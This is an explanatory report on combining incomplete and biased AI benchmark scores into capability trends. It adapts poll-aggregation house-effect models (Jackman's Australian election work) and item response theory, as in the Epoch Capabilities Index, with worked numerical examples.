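# Estimating AI capability trends from many different and biased evaluations

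## The problem: many scores, few of them comparable

Researchers measure progress in AI largely by testing models on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for grading them, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. GPQA Diamond, for instance, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that involve repairing real software. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and independent groups and the benchmarks' creators publish more. Estimating a capability trend means combining these scores into one curve that shows how capable the best models were at each date, and so how quickly they are improving.

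The results are hard to combine because most AI models have scores on only a small share of the tests, and different people may have run the same test quite differently.

### What a score depends on

A score such as "62.7% on ARC-AGI-3" usually comes with the name of an AI model and little else. But the score can also depend on who ran the test, when they ran it, and what software they used. Evaluators call the software and its settings the harness, which includes the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the limit on how much text the model may produce, and the grading.

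ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI model has to work out by playing, and its score compares the number of moves the model makes with the number people needed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the benchmark's maintainer, ARC Prize, reports that the same model's best score on the same games was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The standard harness let GPT-6 Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write, while the other kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. The reasoning effort the evaluator requested changed the score much more on the standard harness, where results ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, than on the other, where they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%.

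Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in an older AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The standard harness discarded the AI model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize does not consider either harness a mistake and now reports both scores. One harness compares AI models under identical minimal conditions, and the other shows what an AI model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

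Smaller differences in how a benchmark is run also make scores harder to compare. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmarks, found that changing only the software that operates the model moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point gap on another benchmark, tau-bench, between two ways of connecting to its own model. OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because it could not get the rest to run.

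Evaluators seldom publish all of these choices, so the resulting differences in scores look to outsiders like disagreement between evaluators. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributed the gap to settings but could not tell which ones. This gap is unusual for GPQA, where most of the developers' figures that Epoch AI compared with its own runs agreed closely.

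The date of a test matters because benchmarks change while keeping their names. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, dropped 8 tasks, repaired 19 and gave every task a flat limit of eight hours. Its maintainers say that such changes require evaluators to run their tests again. The date also matters because of how AI models are hosted. Epoch AI found that companies hosting open models serve new ones with more faults than established ones, so a model can score lower in the week of its release than on the same test a few months later.

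### A table that is four-fifths empty

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compiles scores in a table with a row for each of 179 AI models and a column for each of 38 benchmarks. Only 1,324 of the 6,802 cells, about 19%, contain a score, so the average model had taken about seven of the 38 tests. The table leaves out every model with three or fewer scores, and including them would make it even emptier.

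The gaps are systematic, because evaluators have little reason to run a test when they can predict the result. GPT-2, from 2019, would score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and the reasoning AI models of 2025 would score close to the maximum on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of everyday language understanding. As a result, old AI models have scores mostly on old, easy benchmarks and new AI models mostly on new, hard ones, with some overlap.

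The scores in the filled cells were also not all measured the same way. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself under consistent settings. The other scores came from outside sources, which generally did not use the same harness for every AI model. Where an AI model had several results under different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. This is reasonable because a low score may reflect a poor harness, but it favours AI models that many people have tested. If five results differ only by chance, with a typical error of three points, the highest will on average be about three and a half points above the true score.

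### Noise averages out and bias does not

Part of the disagreement between scores is chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides it in two. Prediction noise arises because an AI model may answer the same question differently on a second try. Data noise arises because the benchmark's authors happened to choose these questions and not another set just as good. The two variances add up to the total:

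$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

For a benchmark of $N$ questions, each marked right or wrong, an AI model with an average score of $p$ has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

An AI model that scores 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of five points, so a model with 52 right answers is not reliably better than one with 50. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, a model near 77% has a standard error of three points. Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for OpenAI's gpt-oss and got averages from 74% to 80%, but could not distinguish the differences from chance.

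Repeating a test reduces only prediction noise, the random variation in a model's answers to the same question. Suppose two AI models both score 50% on 100 questions. The first gets the same 50 right every time, and the second has an even chance on every question. After one run, each score has a standard error of five points. After 16 runs, the second model's error falls to 1.25 points, but the first's stays at five because all of its uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Real AI models fall somewhere in between. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, prediction noise usually accounts for most of the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, so repeated runs are worthwhile. Many evaluators still run a test only once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that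 a single-run score varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is used.

Data noise matters only when a score is meant to measure performance beyond the particular questions on the test, as it must for a capability curve. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, recommend explicit statistical models for benchmark results, partly to distinguish performance on the test's own questions from performance on similar ones. ExecutiveGov's summary defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the fixed questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider population of similar questions.

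Bias is an error that pushes a score in the same direction every time. Epoch AI ran Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, 16 times on GPQA Diamond and got an average of 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The model often failed to put its answer in the required format, and the grading gave no points for those answers. Another 16 runs would narrow the margin of error, but the average would still be about 15%.

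Averaging scores from different evaluators can reduce error if their biases are independent. If ten evaluators have independent biases, typically about six points in either direction, their average will typically be off by about two points. Averaging does not reduce the effect of a flaw they all share. For example, OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified had fundamental problems with design and contamination (test material was in the models' training data), and having more evaluators run the same tasks would not correct for these problems.

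### Capability is an inference

Yi-34B-Chat's score of 15% accurately records how often the AI model gave a right answer in the right form. It is biased only if the test was meant to measure scientific knowledge, which the score understates.

The goal is to measure an AI model's latent capability, usually written $C_m$ for model $m$, which nobody observes directly and which must be inferred from scores. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already adopted a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. They contrast general-purpose AI models with an algorithm that detects a rare disease, where everyone knows what being good at the task means and the choice of measure follows from that. A general-purpose model has no single task, and one question on a broad benchmark may require factual recall, command of language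 and several kinds of reasoning at once.

Even taking the plain average of right answers commits the evaluator to a theory, which psychologists call classical test theory:

$$\text{observed score} = \text{true score} + \text{error}$$

The error has to average zero and be unrelated to the true score. Jo and Wilson think this assumption is reasonable for people but poor for AI models, whose scores shift systematically with the wording of a question, the settings and the surrounding context. Their fuller equation has a separate term for each of these shifts, in addition to the random error.

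Researchers tested seven small open AI models on eight simple tasks, wording each question in 20 different ways. The score on the original wording differed from the average over the rewordings by up to 15 points. On a rhyming task, the original wording lowered the score of a Llama model but raised the scores of a Qwen and a Gemma model, so no single correction for the task would have worked for all three. On another task, the rewordings reversed the ranking of two Qwen models. These models are small and by now old. The shifts were generally smaller in GPT-4.1, and Epoch AI reports that wording typically matters little to modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks. But the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that scores still depend on the test setup, now through the harness instead of the wording.

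Jo and Wilson accept that benchmarks can be good enough as engineering tools if they help developers iterate quickly, but they object when people quote the scores as evidence of something wider. A developer comparing two versions of one AI model on one harness probably doesn't need a theory of capability, but someone drawing a curve across years and dozens of benchmarks does, because the raw scores don't determine how many points on one test equal a point on another. A more elaborate statistical model doesn't remove that need. Ho and colleagues give each AI model a single number for simplicity, and acknowledge that real capabilities do not reduce to one.

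### Why a plain average misleads

The simplest way to combine scores is to average the ones available for each AI model. The invented table below lists three AI models, in order of release, and their scores on three benchmarks. Four of the nine cells are empty.

| AI model | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2023) | 90% | 60% | — | 75% |
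| B (2024) | — | 75% | 20% | 47.5% |
| C (2025) | — | — | 40% | 40% |

B beat A by 15 points on the only benchmark they share, and C beat B by 20 points on the only one they share, yet the averages fall every year, as if AI were getting worse. Suppose the missing scores were 11% for A on the hard benchmark, 95% for B on the easy one, and 98% and 89% for C on the easy and medium ones. The full averages for A, B and C would then be 54%, 63% and 76%, the reverse of the order in the table.

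Comparing AI models only on benchmarks they share doesn't work for A and C, which share none. Filling each gap with the benchmark's average score restores the right order, but it gives A, B and C scores of 60%, 62% and 66%, which shrinks the progress from A to C from 22 points to about 6. The table does connect A to C indirectly, because A and B share the medium benchmark and B and C share the hard one. Using that connection requires estimating how hard the benchmarks are.

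The reversal happens in real data. In ARC Prize's list of results for November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.55% on the three ARC-AGI benchmarks. Inkling 2 Mini scores 84.5% and 49.3% on the first two and has no score for the third. Small is ahead on both tests they share, but its average is lower, 60% against 67%, because Mini never took the hardest test.

Biased evaluators add to the problem. If C's evaluator had used a weak harness that lowered its score on the hard benchmark by 25 points, to 15%, C would have scored below B's 20%, and the chain would show a decline from 2024 to 2025. A reader couldn't tell from the table whether the harness was weak or C really was worse.

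### Evaluators as pollsters, benchmarks as exam questions

Statisticians have dealt with both parts of this problem before. Analysts of opinion polls try to estimate how opinion changed by combining results from many pollsters, each of whom may overstate or understate a party's support by a constant amount (a house effect). Examiners place candidates who sat different papers on one scale by estimating how hard each question was. The proposal for AI is to treat evaluators as pollsters and benchmarks as exam questions, and to jointly estimate the evaluators' biases, the benchmarks' difficulties and the capability of AI models over time.

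Epoch AI already publishes a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, that combines 41 benchmarks by using AI models that have taken several of them. The statistical model behind it, which Ho and colleagues describe, gives each benchmark its own difficulty but has no term for the evaluator. A harness that produces higher scores therefore raises the estimated capability, $C_m$, just as a better AI model would. Estimating a term for the evaluator requires overlap, meaning AI models and benchmarks that more than one evaluator has tested. Ho and colleagues kept only the highest score wherever settings differed, which discarded some of this overlap before they fitted the model.

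## House effects: how poll-pooling separates bias from change

Poll analysts have given each pollster its own bias term for two decades. Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, set out a statistical model that many later analysts have adapted, and applied it to the 2004 Australian federal election. Australian voters rank the candidates, and the count can be reduced to a contest between the two main sides, Labor and the Liberal–National Coalition. Each side's share in that contest is its two-party-preferred vote. The figures below are two-party-preferred shares unless they refer to first preferences, the parties voters rank first.

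Between mid-June and election day on 9 October 2004, five organisations published 66 polls based on more than 72,000 interviews. Their estimates of the Coalition's vote ran from 42% to 54%, a wider range than its actual results in the 22 elections from 1949 to 2001. Two polls may differ because they happened to sample different people, because the pollsters use different methods, or because voters changed their minds in between.

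Averaging polls, like averaging benchmark scores, reduces only chance error. In Jackman's illustration, one poll of 1,400 people puts the Coalition at 53%, with a margin of error of 2.6 points, and another of 2,500 puts it at 50%, with a margin of 2.0. Weighting each poll by its precision (one divided by the squared standard error) gives 51.1%, with a margin of 1.5. This calculation assumes both pollsters are unbiased, but in 2004 differences between pollsters accounted for 41% of the variation in the polls.

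### The two equations

Jackman's measurement equation describes how a poll result comes about. In this report's notation, it is

$$y_i = s_t + h_e + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, \sigma_i^2)$$

where $y_i$ is the Coalition's share in poll $i$, which pollster $e$ took on day $t$. True support on that day is $s_t$, which nobody observes. The house effect $h_e$ is the same in every poll by that pollster, and $\varepsilon_i$ is sampling error, whose typical size $\sigma_i$ follows from the number of people interviewed. For 1,400 people it is about 1.3 points.

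The dynamic equation describes how support moves:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0, \omega^2)$$

Today's support is yesterday's plus a small random step, as likely to be up as down. Statisticians call this a random walk. A typical daily step has size $\omega$, and because the steps partly cancel, support typically moves by $\omega\sqrt{k}$ over $k$ days. If $\omega$ is 0.1 points, support typically moves about half a point in a month and one point over the 114 days that Jackman studied.

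The random walk lets the analyst estimate support on days without a poll, using the polls before and after. The parameter $\omega$ controls how easily the estimated curve bends. When $\omega$ is very small, the curve is almost flat, and the model attributes nearly all the disagreement between polls to bias or sampling error. A large $\omega$ lets the curve follow individual polls closely.

The unknowns are daily support, the five house effects and $\omega$. There are about 120 of them, more than the number of polls. The problem is still manageable because each daily value has to be close to its neighbours.

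Jackman estimates the support curve, the house effects and $\omega$ together because each depends on the others. A house effect is a pollster's typical distance from true support, but estimating true support requires subtracting the house effects. The procedure, called Gibbs sampling, starts with a guess. Each round draws a plausible support curve given the current house effects, then plausible house effects given that curve, then a plausible $\omega$ given the curve's daily steps. Jackman ran 26 million rounds, discarded the first million and kept every thousandth of the rest, which left 25,000 sets of values. Their average is the estimate, and the range that holds the middle 95% expresses the uncertainty. A pollster whose bias is poorly known therefore adds less to the estimate of support than its sample size would suggest.

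The method also needs starting assumptions. Jackman let support on the first day be anywhere from 40% to 60% and capped $\omega$ at one point a day. He assumed that house effects centre on zero with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which is loose enough for the polls to determine the estimated house effects. He also fixed support on election day at the actual result, 52.74%.

### What Jackman found in 2004

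The estimated house effects were large. A negative number means that the pollster understated the Coalition.

| Pollster | Main interview method | House effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | Telephone | +0.1 | −2.0 to +1.8 |
| ACNielsen | Telephone | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.6 |
| Newspoll | Telephone | −2.9 | −4.6 to −1.2 |
| Roy Morgan | Face to face | −4.9 | −6.6 to −3.2 |
| ANU/ninemsn | Internet | −5.7 | −7.3 to −4.2 |
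| Average | | −2.8 | −4.3 to −1.2 |

The biases correlate with the interview method, but that doesn't show the method caused them. For example, people chose whether to join the internet poll, so its bias could come from who took part rather than from the medium.

With the house effects removed, support for the Coalition varies much less than it does in the raw polls. It was 50.6% when the government announced the election on 29 August and 52.7% on election day. The probability that it rose over that period was 0.977, and most of the rise came in the opening weeks of the campaign. In the second-last week, the 95% interval around each day's estimate was at most 3.5 points wide, about the width that a new poll of 3,000 people every day would have given.

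These results depend on each pollster's bias staying constant. All five organisations told Jackman that they had not changed their procedures during the campaign. But Roy Morgan did its last poll by telephone, and the model gives that poll the same house effect as its face-to-face ones. The last days matter most because the election result fixes the curve there. Newspoll's final poll had the Coalition on 50%, 2.7 points below the result, and that gap is close to Newspoll's estimated house effect. If some voters moved to the Coalition in the final two days, a random walk with small steps would count part of that movement as Newspoll's bias.

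### A swing that was a change of pollster

The invented example below has two pollsters, A and B, who each interview 1,000 people per poll. A stops polling after week 4, and B starts in week 3.

| Week | Pollster A | Pollster B | Average of the polls | Average after removing house effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | — | 47% | 49% |
| 2 | 49% | — | 49% | 51% |
| 3 | 48% | 52% | 50% | 50% |
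| 4 | 48% | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | — | 53% | 53% | 51% |
| 6 | — | 51% | 51% | 49% |

The polls average 48% in the first two weeks and 52% in the last two, an apparent swing of four points. But in weeks 3 and 4, when both pollsters surveyed the same electorate, B's results were four points higher than A's. If A's house effect is −2 and B's is +2, support averages 50% at both the start and the end. The remaining movement of about a point is less than the typical sampling error of 1.6 points.

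The model can separate house effects from real change mainly because the two pollsters' polls overlap. Suppose A had stopped after week 3 and B had started in week 4. The polls would then jump four points in a week, and the analyst would have to explain the jump mostly from an assumption about how fast opinion moves. If the random walk has daily steps of 0.1 points, support typically moves about a quarter of a point in a week, so the jump almost certainly comes from the change of pollster. If the daily steps are one point, the most that Jackman allowed, support typically moves 2.6 points in a week, and a real swing is quite plausible.

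Something similar happened in Australia in July 2015, when the contract to run Newspoll passed to Galaxy, which used a mix of automated calls and online panels. A newspaper reported that Labor's first-preference support had risen from 34% in mid-June to 39% in July. In *The Campaign that Wasn't*, Jackman and Mansillo (2018) fitted a model to about 400 polls from the period between the 2013 and 2016 elections, treating the old and new Newspoll as two pollsters. They estimated that the old one understated Labor's support by 1.9 points and the new one overstated it by 1.9, a difference that would account for most of the reported rise. The chapter's summary gives the new Newspoll a smaller bias, 1.2 points at most, but even then the change of pollster would account for about three of the five points.

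Opinion sometimes moves suddenly, and a random walk with small steps would spread a sudden shift over several weeks. Jackman and Mansillo therefore let support jump on dates when they had reason to expect it. They estimate that the Coalition's first-preference support rose five points at once when Malcolm Turnbull replaced Tony Abbott as prime minister in September 2015. A real shift should appear in every pollster's figures, whereas a change in one pollster's method affects only that pollster's figures.

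### Fixing the level

In the invented example, nothing in the polls requires support to be 50%. It could equally be 53%, with house effects of −5 for A and −1 for B. Every predicted poll result would be exactly the same, because for any number $c$

$$(s_t + c) + (h_e - c) = s_t + h_e$$

Polls can therefore show how support changed and how pollsters differ from one another, but not the level of support. Jackman's 2023 slides on the method give two ways to determine that level.

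One way is to anchor the curve to an election. If the invented campaign ended with a result of 53%, $c$ would have to be 3, and both pollsters would have understated the party's support. Polling is an unusually favourable case because elections reveal the true value every few years, and nothing similar exists for the capability of AI models.

The other option is to assume that the house effects sum to zero, so that the pollsters are right on average. An analyst can do this before the election result is known. Jackman made this assumption in a pre-election version of the 2004 study and later reported that the data did not support it. The average house effect was −2.8 points, so forcing it to zero would have lowered the curve by about that much. The final estimate would have put the Coalition on roughly 49.9%, just behind Labor, in an election it won with 52.7%. Galaxy, the most accurate pollster,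 would have appeared to favour the Coalition by almost three points.

*Bayesian Aggregation*, from the Australian blog Mark the Ballot, describes how the blog tracks polls for the 2028 election. It sets the median house effect to zero instead of the mean, which keeps one or two extreme pollsters from shifting the estimated level. This wouldn't have helped in 2004, when the median house effect was Newspoll's −2.9.

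In 2023 the same blog had tried both approaches on one set of polls. When Mark the Ballot (2023) anchored the curve to the May 2022 election, Labor's estimated support was on average 1.3 points lower than when the house effects summed to zero. This suggested that the polls as a group favoured Labor, but the plausible range for their shared error ran from 1.0 points against Labor to 3.5 points in its favour. The anchor was only weakly linked to the later polls because there were few polls soon after the election.

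Anchoring to the election results at both ends of a parliamentary term is stronger, but it fixes the level of support on only two days. The shape of the curve between them still depends on the assumption that house effects are constant. If all the pollsters' errors grew halfway through the term, the model would get the timing of voters' movement wrong.

### Errors that all pollsters share

When house effects sum to zero, an error common to all pollsters becomes part of the estimate of support. It doesn't make the polls disagree, worsen the fit, or widen the interval. How much this matters depends on the usual size of shared errors, which analysts can measure after an election.

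In Australia's 2025 election, all ten final national polls understated Labor's vote, by between 2.2 and 4.2 points, as Goot reports in *The polls*. They averaged 52.3%, and Labor won 55.2%. Goot points out that sampling error would have put roughly as many polls above the result as below it. If each poll had an even and independent chance of landing on either side, all ten would miss in the same direction only once in 512 elections. The estimates ranged only from 51% to 53%, so an analyst who assumed that the polls were right on average would have found house effects of about −1.3 to +0.7 points and missed the 2.9-point average error.

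The average error was just as large in 2019, when the polls pointed to the wrong winner. Mansillo and Jackman (2020), in *Morrison's Miracle*, found that no public poll put the Coalition's first-preference support above 39.5% between August 2018, when Scott Morrison became prime minister, and the election in May 2019. The Coalition won 41.4%, so no weighted average of those polls could have matched the result.

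Shared errors are common elsewhere too. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues (2018) compared 4,221 late polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The error shared by polls of the same election averaged about two percentage points in one direction or the other. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that polls share errors because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote.

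Estimating the shared error at past elections and subtracting it from the next set of polls might work if the error were stable. American state polls have collectively leaned Democratic since 2014, according to *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024). In Australia, the error has been less consistent. The polls favoured Labor by nearly three points in 2004 and again in 2019, were about right on average in 2016, and favoured the Coalition by nearly three points in 2025. Applying Mark the Ballot's earlier 1.3-point correction to the final 2025 polls would have put Labor on 51.0% and increased the error from 2.9 points to 4.2.

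A more cautious approach leaves the estimate unchanged and widens the interval. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) describes a forecasting model with separate terms for house effects and for the bias that all polls in an election share. The shared-bias term cannot be used to determine which way the polls are wrong this time, but it stops the uncertainty from shrinking towards zero as more polls arrive.

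### When a pollster changes its methods

Pollsters revise their methods, often because they did badly at the last election, and a constant house effect then becomes a poor description. In 2017 the New Zealand pollster Reid Research, which had interviewed only by landline, began to take 25% of its sample online. Free Range Stats' *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017), a post on a statistics blog, tested whether this changed its bias by adding a term to the measurement equation for Reid Research's polls:

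$$y_i = s_t + h_e + g\,z_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 for the polls Reid Research took in 2017 and 0 for earlier ones, so $g$ is the change in its house effect. The change was about +1.5 points for the National Party, with a plausible range from 0 to 3, and about −1 for Labour. The new method reduced Reid Research's overstatement of the Greens from about two points to about one. The blog's election forecast hardly changed, since Reid Research was only one of several pollsters.

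This estimate assumes that the other pollsters' house effects stayed the same. If they had all moved online in the same month, the effect would have appeared in the statistical model as a change in public opinion. The starting point is also uncertain. The September post puts Reid Research's earlier bias towards National at roughly zero, but six months before, Free Range Stats' *House effects in New Zealand voting intention polls* (2017) had estimated it at 3.2 points. The earlier calculation projected the polling trend to election day and treated its entire difference from the result as bias, while the later one let support change from day to day and made it match the election results. The estimates probably differ at least partly because the two methods allowed different amounts of late movement, and neither is safe to use as a fixed correction.

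Analysts can also start a new series, as Jackman and Mansillo did for Newspoll. Mark the Ballot does this whenever a pollster announces a change, and looks for unannounced changes by testing whether a pollster's later polls are higher or lower relative to the curve than its earlier ones. Deciding what counts as one pollster can be difficult. Bonham (2019) objected that an early version of Mansillo and Jackman's 2019 analysis grouped polls from two quite different operations because both used the YouGov name. The published chapter instead puts three Galaxy polls from 2019 in the Newspoll series.

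Dividing polls into more series leaves fewer polls for estimating each house effect. De Stefano, Pauli and Torelli (2022), in *Preelectoral Polls Variability*, address this with a hierarchical model in which the pollsters' house effects come from a common distribution. They estimate the distribution's width from the polls. They applied the model to the Italian elections of 2006, 2008 and 2013. For 2013 they had 89 polls from 14 pollsters, with 1 to 19 polls each.

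The common distribution centres on zero, so it pulls each estimated house effect towards zero, and pulls harder when there are few polls. In a simplified version with a known trend, a pollster whose $n$ polls sit on average $d$ points from that trend gets an estimated house effect of

$$d \times \frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\tau$ is the typical size of a house effect and $\sigma$ is the typical error of a single poll. If the two are equal and $d$ is two points, a pollster with one poll gets a house effect of 1.0 and a pollster with 19 polls gets 1.9. Jackman's much looser assumption, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, would leave the single poll's two points almost untouched. The Italian approach protects against mistaking one odd sample for a permanent bias, but it also makes a badly biased newcomer look better than it is.

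De Stefano and colleagues do not anchor their trend to election results, because they think this requires unrealistic assumptions about how preferences change between a poll and the vote. The trend is therefore true support plus whatever bias all the pollsters share, and they expect it to be wrong as a forecast. This matters little because they want to measure how much pollsters differ. Their equation also expresses house effects as multiples of each poll's sampling error, which is harder to defend. It implies that a pollster that quadrupled its sample would halve its bias, although interviewing more people in the same way shouldn't make them more representative. Most of the Italian polls had samples of around 1,000, so this probably had little effect on the results.

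In all three elections, house effects varied about as much as the remaining error in the polls, or more. In simulated polls without house effects, the estimated house effects varied less than the remaining error. House effects were largest when new parties were standing, as in 2013, probably because pollsters adjust their samples using people's past votes, and nobody has a record of voting for a new party.

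De Stefano and colleagues also fitted a version in which each house effect could change smoothly over time. For three of the eight parties in 2013, including the two largest established ones, the differences between pollsters shrank as the election approached. Voters may have been making up their minds, which would leave less for pollsters to adjust. De Stefano and colleagues think pollsters were also moving towards one another's figures, which would have made the polls agree more without making them more accurate. The final predictions had larger errors in 2013 than in the other two elections.

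## Item response models: separating difficulty from capability

Pollsters all measure the same thing, a party's share of the vote, but one AI evaluator may report 90% and another 40% only because the second used a harder test. A house effect can't correct for this because it is a constant, while the gap between two tests depends on which model takes them. A weak model might score 90% on one test and 60% on another, a gap of 30 points, while a strong model might score 98% and 89%, a gap of 9 points.

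Psychologists developed item response models for exams, where an "item" is a question. These models estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate from the same set of answers.

### The curve for one question

The most common version gives each question a difficulty and a slope. The chance that a candidate answers correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

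where $\theta$ is the candidate's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is its slope. The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 73%, 2 into 88% and 3 into 95%, and negative numbers give the mirror image, so −1 becomes 27%.

Ability and difficulty enter the formula only as a difference, so they are on the same scale. A candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A candidate one unit better has a 73% chance if the slope is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. A question with a steep slope separates candidates just above its difficulty from those just below it, but gives little information about candidates further away.

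Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, applied the method to AI systems that play video games, treating each game as a question. They describe a standard way to estimate abilities, difficulties and slopes, which the statistician Allan Birnbaum proposed in the 1960s. The analyst starts with a rough guess at each candidate's ability, such as the number of right answers, and finds the difficulties and slopes that best fit the answers given those abilities. The analyst then re-estimates the abilities from these difficulties and slopes, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. Jackman's procedure for polls had the same circular structure, with house effects in place of difficulties.

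A simpler version gives all questions the same slope, and a more elaborate one adds a third parameter for lucky guesses. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the three on AI models' answers. Its results for the English science and mathematics questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, imply that the average probability (geometric mean) each version gave to the AI models' actual answers was 83.7% with a common slope, 88.2% with separate slopes and 88.5% with the guessing parameter added. Separate slopes are clearly worth including, but the guessing parameter adds very little even on a test where guessing is possible, probably because few AI models today are weak enough to guess at most of MMLU.

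### Comparing AI models that never took the same test

Suppose that the benchmark scores of the three invented AI models from the start follow the same curve as the chance of answering a question correctly, and that every slope is 1. Then the odds of success (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) differ between any two of these models by the same factor on every benchmark.

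On the medium benchmark, A's odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and B's are 75 to 25, or 3, so B's odds are twice A's on every benchmark. On the hard benchmark, B's score of 20% gives odds of 0.25 and C's score of 40% gives odds of 0.67, so C's odds are 2.67 times B's on every benchmark. These two ratios are enough to fill in the missing scores. For example, A's odds on the hard benchmark should be half of B's, or 0.125, which is a score of 11%. The table below shows the predicted scores in brackets and sets the medium benchmark's difficulty to zero.

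| AI model | Easy (difficulty −1.8) | Medium (0) | Hard (2.5) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | (11%) | 0.4 |
| B | (95%) | 75% | 20% | 1.1 |
| C | (98%) | (89%) | 40% | 2.1 |

The fit puts C 1.7 units ahead of A. A and C are linked only through B's scores, so an error in either of those scores would widen or narrow the estimated gap.

The estimated gaps also depend on the assumed slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would put C 0.5 units ahead of B instead of 1.0. Five scores are too few to determine which slope is right. Estimating the slope requires more AI models, spread over a range of capability and each tested on at least two benchmarks.

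Real data have the same structure with many more connections. In Epoch AI's 2025 data for three mathematics benchmarks, Llama 2-70B has a score only on GSM8K, a set of school problems (70%). GPT-5 has scores only on a mock version of the AIME, a selective competition (87%), and on FrontierMath (25%). Several AI models have scores on both GSM8K and the mock AIME, including GPT-4o mini (91% and 7%) and Llama 3.1-8B (82% and 3%). These models link the two tests only weakly, because most of them score near the top on GSM8K and near the bottom on the mock AIME. If Llama 2-70B's index value depended on this link alone, it would be very uncertain.

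The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares two models directly, on benchmarks they share, and indirectly, through the results of other models. The indirect comparisons can outweigh the direct one. One version of the index put Llama 2-70B at 116.8 and Llama 3.1-8B at 115.6, even though Llama 3.1-8B scored 12 points higher on GSM8K.

### From questions to whole benchmarks

The ECI applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation as

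$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of AI model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. An AI model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The curve looks the same as before, but the slope now has a different source. A benchmark score is the average of many questions, and Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, write it that way:

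$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma\big(a_j(\theta - b_j)\big)$$

Suppose every question in two invented benchmarks has a slope of 1. The questions in the first all have difficulty 0, while those in the second are split equally among difficulties −3, 0 and 3. An AI model with capability 0 should score 50% on both. An AI model with capability 2 should score 88% on the first but only 71% on the second, because a third of the second benchmark's questions are still too hard for it. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions therefore has a shallower slope than one whose questions are equally hard.

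Epoch AI illustrates the difference with WeirdML, which tests AI models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

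The last row follows from the equation. Scores of 80% and 20% correspond to odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the capability distance between them is $2\ln 4/\alpha_b$, or $2.77/\alpha_b$. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on this scale. Scores on ARC-AGI would rise from 20% to 80% over about two thirds of that gap, and scores on WeirdML over nearly twice the gap.

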